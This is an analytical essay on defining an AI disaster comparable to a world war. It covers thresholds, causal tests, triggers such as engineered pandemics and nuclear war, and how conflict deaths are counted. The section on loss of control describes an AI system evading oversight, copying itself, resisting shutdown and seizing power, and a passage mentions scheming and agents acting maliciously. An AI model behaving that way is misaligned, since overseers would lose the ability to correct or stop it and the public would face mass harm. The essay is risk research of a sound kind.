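# Defining an AI disaster on the scale of a world war: triggers, thresholds and measures of harm

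## What a definition of such a disaster has to settle

An AI disaster on the scale of a world war is an event in which the use, misuse or failure of artificial intelligence causes death and destruction comparable with the two world wars. Analysts discuss several routes, including engineered pandemics, attacks on power grids and military escalation that automated systems start or speed up. No such event has happened, but lawmakers, AI companies and researchers have to say in advance what would count as a "catastrophe" because legal duties and published forecasts already depend on the word.

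Laws, company policies and studies use very different thresholds. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on advanced AI, apply to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous model capabilities, starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about outcomes as bad as a million deaths. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an early academic survey of the field, gave ten million deaths as a clear case of a global catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

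| Deaths | Alternative in money | Label | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 (or serious injuries) | More than $1 billion | Catastrophic risk | California and New York, per *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* |
| Thousands (or grave injuries) | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Severe harm | OpenAI |
| More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | Catastrophic | Saeri and colleagues |
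| 10 million | $10 trillion | Global catastrophe | Bostrom and Cirkovic |
| *Tens of millions* | | | *Second World War, for comparison* |
| More than 10% of people alive, roughly 800 million | None | Global catastrophe | Forecasting Research Institute |

No published standard seems to use a world war as its threshold. The closest is ten million deaths. Bostrom and Cirkovic list both world wars among the disasters that passed that mark, and when the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the odds of various calamities, one member wrote of "world-war level deaths (10m+)". But Bostrom and Cirkovic gave ten million only as an example of a death toll that would qualify. They held that 10,000 deaths would not, left the definition vague for anything in between, and saw no need yet for a precise cut-off. A year later, Baum (2009) reviewed their book and treated the example as a threshold,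 giving the definition as roughly ten million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, or more.

### The five parts

A death toll does not settle by itself whether an event qualifies. A workable definition has five parts:

- The trigger is the event or process that sets the disaster off, such as a cyberattack or a military escalation. A definition can admit every trigger or only some.
- The harm measure is the quantity that says how bad the disaster was: deaths, money lost, services lost. "Deaths" still leaves a choice between direct deaths and excess deaths, which are all deaths above the number expected had the disaster not happened, including those from hunger or disease.
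- The threshold is the value of the harm measure at which the label applies.
- The event boundary is the rule for what counts as one disaster: its time window, its area and which harms to add together.
- The causal test is the rule for deciding whether AI caused the harm, for example that the harm would not have happened without AI.

The post *Probability of AI-caused disaster* collects questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that come close to settling all five points. One resolves as "yes" if the human population falls by at least 10% in any period of five years or less. A follow-up is about a catastrophe "resulting principally from" the deployment of AI. Together they set a harm measure (the fall in population), a threshold, a time window and a causal test, and they narrow the trigger to some failure of AI.

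The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus both set the threshold at 10% of the population within five years, but they measure it differently. The institute counts deaths among people alive at the start of the period, while Metaculus counts the net change in population, which includes births. Roughly 800 million deaths would meet the institute's threshold. Meeting Metaculus's would take about 1.5 billion if the deaths were spread over the full five years and births continued at the current rate of about 130 million a year.

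A hypothetical case shows how much depends on each part of the definition. Suppose a criminal group uses an AI agent to break into the control systems of a dozen national power grids. The blackout kills 40,000 people in its first month, and hunger and disease kill three million more over the next two years. Two of the countries blame each other and go to war, and the fighting kills eight million. The total is just over 11 million deaths, so the event qualifies under a definition that accepts any trigger, counts excess deaths, sets the threshold at ten million, includes everything that follows within five years, and requires only that the harm would not have happened without AI.

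Changing just one part of the definition can change whether this event qualifies, even when everyone agrees on the facts. If the definition admits only AI systems that escape human control, the event does not qualify, because people directed the attack. If it counts only direct deaths, from the first month of the blackout and from the fighting, the toll is about eight million, which is below the threshold. If the threshold is a tenth of humanity, the toll is far too low. If the war counts as a separate disaster, three million deaths remain. If AI has to be the principal cause, the case is at best arguable, because two governments chose to fight and most of the dead died in their war.

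At a threshold of 50 deaths, most of these choices would make no difference, because the blackout alone kills 800 times that many people in a month, even if deaths from the hunger and the war are excluded. With a higher threshold, more of the deaths may have to come from later consequences, and whether the disaster qualifies then depends heavily on the event boundary and the causal test. Some scenarios would still be easy to classify, such as a pathogen designed with AI that killed ten million people directly. But a definition at world-war scale has to specify the event boundary and the causal test more precisely than a law with a threshold of 50 deaths does.

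Samotsvety, a forecasting group, let one event count under several headings, so an AI-invented biological weapon used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. Even so, one forecaster assumed that AI-powered wars belonged under AI, while another was unsure whether AI-caused wars did. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI would cause more than a million direct deaths in a single year of the coming decade ranged from 1% to 40%. Some of that spread may reflect different tests for what counts as caused by AI rather than different expectations about what will happen.

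### Disaster, catastrophe, existential catastrophe

Crisis managers do not always distinguish between "emergencies", "disasters" and "crises". The Belfer Center's *Navigating Poly-crisis*, a Harvard paper on crisis management in the United States, treats the three terms as broadly interchangeable. Two texts from 2024 do rank such terms, without relying on a number.

One definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies. Its paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, by Karine Perset and Luis Aranda, first describes an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. A "serious AI incident" involves graver harm of the same kinds, and one death is enough to qualify.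 An "AI disaster" is a serious AI incident that disrupts the working of a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope, using its own resources".

Perset and Aranda based the OECD definition on those of the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation and the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). In UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, a disaster is a serious disruption "at any scale", and the capacity to cope appears only in a note underneath. The OECD moved it into the definition itself, where it takes the place of a threshold. The rest of the definition is broad. Harm may follow "directly or indirectly" from AI, a series of events can count as one incident, and the effects may be local and immediate or widespread and lasting.

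How large an AI failure must be to count as a disaster under the OECD's definition depends on where it happens. A fatal failure that closed the only hospital on a small island could qualify, while the same failure at one hospital in Paris probably would not. The words "may test" lower the threshold further, since almost any serious disruption tests somebody's capacity. This is not a problem for the OECD's purpose. *Name it to tame it*, the organisation's post on the project, describes the aim as consistent reporting of incidents across countries, with each jurisdiction free to decide which ones to address. But the definition would put the hospital closure on the island in the same category as a disaster on the scale of a world war.

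*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), written by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ranks crises by the response they demand. Emergencies call for local crisis management, and disasters call for regional management. Catastrophes require the highest levels of state response; their effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged, and they cause large-scale losses of life or economic vitality. Existential risks threaten to overwhelm every state's ability to respond and to end in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization. The lower levels resemble American disaster relief, which Howitt and Leonard describe as a "bottom-up" system. Local authorities carry the first and usually the main responsibility, and state or federal aid comes mainly when local means are inadequate or exhausted.

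A world war is a catastrophe on this spectrum. The two world wars drew on everything governments had and destroyed some governments, while others kept functioning. But a nationwide financial meltdown, one of Drexel and Withers's examples, can also be a catastrophe, so the rank is correct but not very informative. It also combines the damage with the quality of the response, because a badly run government can turn a disaster into a catastrophe. Combining the two makes sense for AI, since AI tools, Drexel and Withers argue, can both start a crisis and degrade the public information that a state needs to get through it.

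Catastrophic and existential risks differ in whether humanity can recover. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population and humanity can eventually recover, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. They count people affected, which is a looser measure than people killed. The 1918 influenza, one of their historical examples, killed 50 to 100 million people, perhaps 3 to 6% of those then alive. Public debate often fails to distinguish catastrophic from existential risks. People in the AI field like to quote a "p(doom)", their guess at the probability that AI ends in doomsday, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) found that some of them mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society.

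The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, prefers to define as an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Extinction would usually qualify, and so would a worldwide dictatorship that never ended. A disaster on the scale of a world war falls below this boundary as long as the survivors can rebuild. Because the boundary depends on permanent loss rather than the death toll, a permanent tyranny that took power without killing anyone could cross it, even though a war that killed 80 million people might not.

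### What a number adds and what it loses

If a definition includes a number, people can apply it separately and get the same answer. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", which caused trouble for outside reviewers of its safety case, a structured argument that an AI model was unable to scheme, meaning to work covertly against the people overseeing it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how the reviewers assembled their own definition from the RAISE Act and the harm levels of Britain's National Protective Security Authority. They settled on more than $1 billion of economic impact, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

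A figure for severity leaves other questions open, including how likely the outcome is. OpenAI has a figure for severe harm, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) judged it vague as a statement of how much risk the company will tolerate, because OpenAI attached no probability to any specific risk.

Estimates can also lose their context when they are reported elsewhere. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened its report on the survey with a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". The article gives the full definition further down, but an expert could have assigned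 probability to that outcome while picturing a financial crash in which nobody died. Saeri and colleagues warn that the three thresholds may not be equally severe, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Their scale also has no separate level for disasters as deadly as a world war. In the severity table that MIT FutureTech published with the results, the top level covers everything from a million deaths to an "existential threat to humanity", so an event that killed 50 million people would get the same rating as either.

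### Who needs a definition

Thresholds vary partly because people want a definition for different purposes. Lawmakers need a threshold that courts can apply and that creates duties well before the worst outcome. Companies have to decide whether to release a particular model and also have to obey the law, so OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, uses 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May 2026, the company said that its Preparedness Framework, which has a much higher threshold, remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

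Forecasters need a question that people can resolve years later without dispute, which favours large, countable outcomes over judgments about capacity. Insurers need losses measured in money and need to know which losses belong to the same event, because a policy may cap the payout for each event. They have less use for a definition of the most extreme disasters. Bostrom and Cirkovic observed that professionals in insurance and finance are usually preoccupied with "more limited and imminent challenges".

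Emergency planners care less about the number of deaths than about whether anyone is left to organise help, so the OECD and CNAS wordings suit them better than a death threshold does. Some planners do consider the most extreme disasters. RAND (2024) drew on advice from officials at FEMA, the US disaster agency, about what the federal government most needed to know about managing threats of civilizational collapse and human extinction. Nobody in these groups has an obvious professional reason to set a threshold at ten million deaths, which may be why no standard exists for a disaster on the scale of a world war.

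## Events that could set off an AI disaster of this size

Analysts discuss six main triggers for a very large AI disaster. Only an engineered pandemic and a war between major powers could kill tens of millions of people directly. A cyberattack on power grids, a financial crash or a build-up of lesser harms would first have to lead to famine, disease or war. Loss of human control over AI systems fits neither group because it leaves open how people would die. An AI system that escaped control would still need a pathogen, a weapon or some other means of killing on that scale.

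| Trigger | Harm that would show first | How fast harm would build up | Tens of millions of deaths without a further step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Deaths | Weeks to years | Yes |
| Attack on infrastructure, or its failure | Services and money lost | Hours, with most deaths weeks or months later | Unlikely |
| War between major powers | Deaths | Hours if nuclear, otherwise months to years | Yes |
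| Loss of control over AI | Possibly none at first | Unknown | Only by way of another trigger |
| Financial collapse | Money lost | Minutes to days | No |
| Lesser harms that reinforce one another | Scattered across many measures | Years to decades | No |

The evidence for most of these scenarios is thin. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security, compared AI with five other hazards, including nuclear war and supervolcanoes. It treated AI mainly as an amplifier of existing dangers, and found "inadequate evidence" that the amplification would lead to a global catastrophe in the period it covered. It also found little rigorous modelling. Researchers have since built quantitative models of AI-aided bioterrorism and cyberattacks, which the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues placed among the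 most severe dangers. These models mostly describe events much smaller than a world war.

### An engineered pandemic

An AI model could give someone who wants to cause an epidemic the knowledge they lack. The attacker could then produce and release a dangerous pathogen, and the disease could spread faster than health services can contain it. Deaths would mount within weeks and continue until a vaccine or another countermeasure arrived, which could take months or years.

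A biological attack could match a world war mainly because a pathogen multiplies without further help from the attacker. Killing ten times as many people with bombs takes roughly ten times as many bombs, while a contagious virus mostly needs more time to spread. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which was natural, killed tens of millions of people. A virus that infected half of humanity would kill ten million people even if only one in 400 of those infected died.

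*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, estimates this risk from tests of what AI models can do, historical cases and expert judgment. If AI added ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the paper estimates that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year.

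"Expected" deaths are an average that includes years with no such epidemic. Dividing the 12,000 by the rise in probability, 0.85 percentage points, gives about 1.4 million deaths for an average epidemic of this kind. That is above the one-million threshold in the survey by Saeri and colleagues but well below ten million. Epidemics vary enormously in size, though, so an occasional one could be far worse than the average. The estimated damage is higher in scenarios where AI or other tools also help to discover new viruses.

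Experts gave similar answers when asked directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI models gained several capabilities that were then hypothetical, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. In both exercises, AI multiplies the risk by five to seven. Neither figure gives the chance that such an epidemic would kill ten million people, a hundred times the number in the experts' question.

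*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives a much larger estimate, putting the cost of a pandemic released by an AI system at $100 trillion to $140 trillion. It assumes fatality rates loosely modelled on the Black Death in Europe, which give 2 billion to 2.8 billion deaths, and values each death at $50,000. Because the death toll is assumed, the estimate describes what a modern Black Death would cost and is not evidence that AI could cause one.

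Most doubts concern the step from knowledge to a working weapon. Willis and colleagues point out that an attacker also needs physical tools. They cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers redirected a drug-discovery AI system towards toxic molecules. The system readily produced designs, but somebody would still have had to make the substances. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises a more recent scientific assessment, which also found substantial uncertainty about the real-world risk because of the practical barriers to producing such weapons.

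Another doubt is whether AI could cause extinction, which matters much less for a smaller disaster. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer described his team's search for any way AI could kill everyone. A pathogen that was 99.99% lethal would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and the main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves. A pathogen could cause a disaster the size of a world war without reaching those communities.

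### Attacks on infrastructure, and its failure

Cyberattacks have so far mainly disrupted services and caused financial losses. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, cites WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted Britain's National Health Service and cost it £92 million. The $10 trillion loss that Bostrom and Cirkovic gave as an example of a global catastrophe is tens of thousands of times larger.

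AI could make such attacks worse in three ways, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Attackers could launch more attacks, succeed in a larger share of them, and go after victims that are more valuable or better defended. The calculation follows steps set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025):

1. Choose a set of representative attack scenarios, and estimate for each how often attackers try, how likely they are to get through each stage, and how much damage a success does.
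2. Fill in these values for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
3. Ask experts how the values would change if AI models reached particular scores on benchmarks.
4. Draw many random combinations from the experts' ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, to get a distribution for the total risk.

The result is an expected economic loss per year, which helps a company or regulator decide how much to spend on security. But a thousand ransom demands and one rare nationwide blackout can have the same expected loss, and the figure does not count deaths, so it cannot show whether an attack on infrastructure would be comparable to a war.

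People would die as services that depend on electricity failed. Pumps would stop, refrigerated food and medicine would spoil, and hospitals would run out of fuel for their generators. The power could fail in seconds, but most of the deaths would come weeks or months later. The argument for a very high death toll depends on many systems failing together, leaving no neighbouring region able to help. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) mentions a few places that much of the world depends on, such as internet connection points, narrow shipping canals and the regions that grow most of its grain.

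A disaster of this size doesn't require an attacker. Bales notes that AI could make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces and still cause larger accidents, if the systems that depend on it are so closely connected that one fault brings them all down.

The main reason to doubt that an infrastructure attack could kill millions is that engineers would start repairs at once, and an outage would have to last for months over a very large area before hunger could kill that many people. Maas and colleagues considered attacks with autonomous weapons on the world's critical points and were unsure that even these would cause a million casualties. In the hypothetical blackout in the previous section, nearly all the deaths came later, from hunger, disease and a war. An infrastructure attack would probably have to cause deaths in similar ways to become a disaster of this size, most directly by starting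 a war.

### War, including nuclear war

The two world wars killed tens of millions of people, mostly with conventional weapons, so AI could contribute to a disaster of this size by helping to start a long war between major powers, even if it had no role in nuclear weapons. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* lists three ways in which very advanced AI could cause or worsen such a war. Faster weapons development could raise the stakes of a conflict by making the future look all-or-nothing, AI could lead to weapons more destructive than nuclear ones, and automated systems could miscalculate or undermine deterrence.

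Public debate has focused on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator. Maas and colleagues assessed whether these weapons could reach a threshold of one million deaths across several regions, within minutes to several years, and concluded that they were unlikely to do so soon. They discuss an estimate that assumes small armed drones cost $100 each, half hit their target, and delivery doubles the total cost. An attack with 100,000 casualties would then cost $40 million, and one with ten million casualties would take 20 million drones and cost $4 billion. A large state could afford this, but 20 million drones equals four years of worldwide consumer drone sales at the 2020 rate.

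Part of their evidence is out of date. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy about 2,000 attack drones in a decade, but Ukraine alone has since built more than a million drones in a single year. Two other objections still hold. An attacker would have to get millions of short-range weapons past any defences and close to the victims, and most of the states best able to do this already have nuclear weapons.

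Nuclear war could reach the scale of a world war within hours. American planners in 1955 expected their strikes to kill 60 million people in the Soviet Union. The 1962 plan would have killed about 285 million in the countries it targeted. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning, later recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths worldwide, including deaths from fallout in neutral and allied countries. These figures, collected by Maas and colleagues, are based on much larger arsenals than today's. But a single modern weapon used on a city could kill hundreds of thousands of people, so a few dozen could kill more than ten million.

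Famine might then kill more people than the explosions, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the climate. Maas and colleagues cite estimates that a war with 100 bombs would cut maize and wheat harvests in the United States and China by 20 to 40% for five years and put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. Scientists still dispute the climate models, and the two billion figure is an estimate of people at risk, not of deaths. Willis and colleagues broadly agree, and describe hundreds of millions of direct deaths and billions of indirect deaths as possible.

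No one therefore needs to show that a nuclear war could be large enough. The open question is whether AI makes one more likely, and Maas and colleagues describe six routes by which it might:

1. AI takes part in the launch decision, by authorising a strike or choosing the targets. They found few governments interested in this, and American officials insisted on keeping a human involved. There is a precedent, however. The Soviet Perimeter system, once switched on in a crisis, could launch the arsenal semi-automatically if its sensors detected an attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin.
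2. AI speeds up fighting and leaves leaders less time to decide. Exaggerated beliefs about a rival's AI could have the same effect, even if the rival never deployed it.
3. AI fails in something on which nuclear forces depend, such as a power grid, an intelligence database or the vehicles that carry warheads.
4. AI-generated falsehoods corrupt the information that leaders rely on. A third party could use them to set two nuclear powers against each other.
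5. Attackers use AI to break into nuclear command systems. An intrusion aimed at conventional forces could look the same to the defender if both kinds of force share equipment.
6. AI weakens the belief that a nuclear attack would bring certain retaliation. If cheap naval drones could track missile submarines, one government might think it could destroy them first, and the other might feel pressed to fire before losing them. Competition could also push states to deploy unsafe systems early.

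A war could start along these routes deliberately, because one side sees an advantage in striking first, or through false information, a third party's provocation, or an accident in which nobody made a properly informed decision to launch. Willis and colleagues think the least likely scenario is the one familiar from films, in which a badly designed system fires weapons that no human meant to use. They think AI is much more likely to mislead the people who still hold the authority to launch, for instance with a false warning of an incoming strike.

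A 2025 RAND study concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons because of strict safeguards in command and control, according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). The study added that this could change if AI entered the chain of decisions or gained unauthorised access. Safeguards of that sort protect well against a machine that tries to launch missiles, but much less against a president who orders a launch because the information on the screen is wrong.

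The broader reason for doubt is that many false alarms and crises have passed without a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states. Nobody knows how likely such a war is or how much AI changes that likelihood. Willis and colleagues report that published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%.

### Wars outside the great powers

Most research on AI and war deals with direct confrontation between great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) disputes the assumption that other wars matter much less. It covers civil wars, proxy wars, wars between smaller states, wars between a great power and a smaller state, and conflicts with armed groups. It argues that these wars could raise the risk of catastrophe by drawing in great powers, helping terrorists, and increasing the danger of losing control over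 AI.

For the first of these, they write the risk as the product of four quantities: how often such wars occur, how often great powers join on opposing sides, how often that involvement creates pressure to escalate, and how often nobody manages to defuse it. The last factor deserves the most attention. If governments defused 98% of these crises and AI lowered that rate to 96%, failures would rise from 2% to 4% and the number of great-power wars would double.

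No proxy war of the Cold War grew into a direct great-power war, which Kempkey and colleagues attribute to continuous and sometimes barely successful crisis management. They have reasons to expect it to become somewhat less reliable. Cold War leaders had hours to decide, could talk to each other, and could deny responsibility for what their allies did. Faster autonomous systems leave less time to decide and make responsibility harder to deny, and synthetic media make crisis messages harder to trust. There are also more conflicts that could escalate. Researchers at Uppsala counted 61 active conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most since their data begin in 1946. Smaller wars also serve as testing grounds for military AI, which could speed up an arms race.

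On terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues argue that war zones teach practical skills that no chatbot can pass on. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. They acknowledge that what has spread from war zones so far is human skill rather than knowledge of AI. They also expect the number of attempts and the success rate to rise more clearly than the severity of each attack, so terrorism would still fall far short of ten million deaths unless it involved a pathogen.

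The paper does not establish how large any of these effects are. Its probability ratings express confidence that a risk would increase but do not measure the size of the increase. The paper aimed to judge whether smaller wars could be within a factor of ten of great-power conflict in importance, but it did not estimate the risk from great-power conflict, so that question remains unanswered. Its case for including smaller wars is still good, because a definition limited to wars that begin between great powers would exclude one that began as the First World War did, with Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia.

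### Loss of control over AI systems

In this scenario an AI system evades oversight, copies itself, resists attempts to shut it down and gains access to systems in the physical world. It might then help produce weapons, attack infrastructure or take over institutions. How quickly harm built up could depend on the method it used, and there might be a long period before that with no measurable harm.

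One participant in the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's team, argues that control makes mass killing easy. A ruler with full power over a population can order one part of it to kill another, as historical genocides have shown, and an AI system with such power would not need to act quickly. The argument is persuasive about what could follow a complete loss of control, but it assumes that an AI system could get that much power, which sceptics doubt.

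Vermeer concluded that AI would need four things to exterminate humanity: the goal of doing so, control over the key physical systems, the ability to recruit human helpers and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. His team thought none of their extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

A disaster the size of a world war would require much less of an AI system than human extinction would. The system would not have to keep running without humans, since nearly everyone would survive. It would not need the goal of killing anyone either, because people could die as a side effect of its pursuit of another goal. It would still need control over physical systems, or enough influence over the people who control them. Vermeer's study also includes a slow route, the secret manufacture of a few hundred million tonnes of very potent greenhouse gases. The effects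 would appear first in temperature records, and the deaths might fall outside any five-year window.

There seems to be no independent estimate of how many people a loss of control over AI would kill. The figure in *The Loss of Control Playbook* is an estimate for a pandemic, and any other estimate would also have to take its death toll from a specific kind of disaster. Forecasters therefore risk counting the same deaths twice, once under the AI system that caused them and once under the pathogen.

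Whether current systems could do any of this is disputed. Axios reported in September 2026 that the International AI Safety Report had found existing systems incapable of causing a loss of control. AI would first have to become much better at planning over long periods and at hiding what it does. The article also cited recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so the finding is reassuring about present systems but is little guide to models a year or two away. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, told the Associated Press that doomsday arguments were "sci-fi" and helped AI companies recruit staff. The help with recruiting may explain why the companies like these arguments, but it isn't evidence for or against them.

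Kempkey and colleagues also suggest that war could help set off an AI disaster. A government under attack may deploy AI before anyone has tested it properly, and a weak state may hand administrative or military work to AI because it has lost the people who used to do it. They call this the most speculative part of their argument and do not quantify it.

### Financial and economic collapse

Financial losses would build up faster than any other harm except a nuclear attack, since automated trading can move prices within seconds. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in one day because of a fault in new high-speed trading software. Willis and colleagues use the case to suggest that, as banks and funds come to rely on AI for rapid and risky decisions, losses could spread through the market before people could correct or reverse them.

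The example is convincing evidence that such a failure could happen quickly, but almost no evidence of how large it could be. Knight's loss fell on one firm and was less than 0.5% of the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. Willis and colleagues give no estimate for a market-wide failure. Exchanges can suspend trading and central banks can lend to troubled banks, but neither would help much if the underlying problem were that large numbers of people had lost their income to automation.

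Even an enormous stock-market crash would kill few people directly. To match the death toll of a world war, it would have to cause mass hunger or help cause a conflict. The crash of 1929 is the obvious precedent, because the depression that followed helped the Nazis to power. But war in Europe began ten years after the crash, and many governments made decisions in between, so few definitions would count the deaths of the Second World War as losses from the crash.

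A financial trigger matters most for definitions that count financial losses as an alternative to deaths. A collapse that destroyed $10 trillion of wealth would meet the example threshold Bostrom and Cirkovic gave, even if nobody died.

### Lesser harms that reinforce one another

The remaining trigger is a set of separate harms that make one another worse, with no single starting point. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this a polycrisis. In his model, AI will cause several such harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth. He claims that these will interact, so that the total harm is much greater than the sum of what each would have done alone, and is large enough to cause a catastrophe.

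The claim about interaction carries most of the weight, and Bales supports it with one general mechanism. Some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with the others. He describes four ways in which this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality lead to unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and public patience. During the Covid pandemic, Britain's health system had little spare capacity at the peaks.
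- Wealthy people can buy protection from many of the harms, so those with the most power to act have the least reason to.
- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is going wrong.

The effects can also reinforce each other. If disinformation makes institutions work badly, unemployment may rise, and people who feel abandoned may become easier to deceive.

From there Bales sees three paths to existential catastrophe, none of which requires a particular number of deaths. A few people, companies or states could gain extreme and lasting power. Competing groups could hand more and more decisions to AI until nobody was effectively in charge. Or an AI system could seize power, which would be easier if society had already been weakened and had delegated much of its authority.

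Bales mentions only in a footnote that a weakened society would be more exposed to other disasters, such as pandemics and nuclear war. This may be the paper's most important point about the death toll, because it explains how deaths could reach the tens of millions. A virus that a functioning health system could contain might kill many times more people if hospitals were already overwhelmed and half the population distrusted official advice. A false warning of a missile attack is more dangerous if the officials who would normally check it have been replaced or are no longer believed.

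Bales argues that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, in the way that NASA studies how a mission might fail, not that one will happen. He assumes that power at first stays divided among many people and institutions, and that change is slow enough for humans to follow. He deliberately leaves out most of what could go right. For example, AI may strengthen cyber defence more than it helps attackers, and a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents later ones. Interactions can reduce harm as well as increase it, and his model cannot show which effect would be larger.

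Nobody has published a death toll for a polycrisis, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Its early harms would appear over years or decades in separate statistics on unemployment, cybercrime losses and public trust, and many would have causes besides AI. If a pandemic then killed 20 million people in countries that might have contained it before those harms, the deaths would be recorded only as pandemic deaths.

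## Counting deaths, in wars and in AI disasters

The death toll of a war depends on which deaths are counted as part of it. Soldiers who die in combat clearly belong, but the main datasets on armed conflict differ on whether they count a soldier who dies of typhus behind the lines, or a family that starves after an army takes the harvest. Depending on which deaths are included, the Second World War killed about 17 million people or as many as 85 million. The number of deaths an AI disaster would need to match that war is therefore up to five times higher under the broadest count than under the narrowest.

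### Which deaths belong to a war

Researchers usually separate wars from lesser conflicts at 1,000 battle deaths in a year. This threshold comes from the Correlates of War project, which the political scientist David Singer started at the University of Michigan in the 1960s. Sarkees, in *The COW Typology of War*, gives the current definition of war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. The total counts only armed personnel, not civilians. It includes those who die later of their wounds or of diseases caught in the war zone, partly because most records do not report deaths from disease separately. Massacres of unarmed people do not qualify as wars because they do not involve sustained combat between armed forces.

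UCDP, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden, uses the same figure but counts different people. It records an armed conflict once fighting kills 25 people in a calendar year, and a war once it kills 1,000. It includes civilians killed in crossfire or bombing but not deaths from hunger and disease, and it records deliberate attacks on civilians separately as "one-sided violence". PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, also counts soldiers and civilians killed in combat.

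Our World in Data's *How major sources collect data on conflicts and conflict deaths* compares these datasets with several others, including Project Mars, which covers conventional wars since 1800, and the Conflict Catalog, which goes back to 1400.

| Dataset | Whose deaths | Causes of death | Smallest conflict included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War | Combatants | Fighting, disease, starvation | 1,000 deaths in a year |
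| Project Mars | Combatants | Fighting | 500 deaths |
| UCDP | Combatants and civilians | Fighting and deliberate attacks | 25 deaths in a year |
| PRIO | Combatants and civilians | Fighting | 25 deaths in a year |
| Conflict Catalog | Combatants and civilians | Fighting, disease, starvation | 32 deaths in a year |

The 1,000-death threshold identifies wars but does little to distinguish them by size. Thirteen conflicts passed it in 2025, the most since 1992, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people that year, including 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. These figures are cautious because the programme's researchers want each death verified and use the lower estimate when they cannot tell which source is more reliable. Still, at the 2025 rate, organised violence would take nearly three centuries to kill as many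 people as the Second World War did.

Battle deaths would be a poor measure for most AI disasters. A virus designed with AI, or a blackout that led to famine, could kill 50 million people without a single battle death. Under the Correlates of War rule, the death toll of the hypothetical power-grid attack described earlier would include only the soldiers among the eight million war dead and would leave out the three million people who died of hunger and disease.

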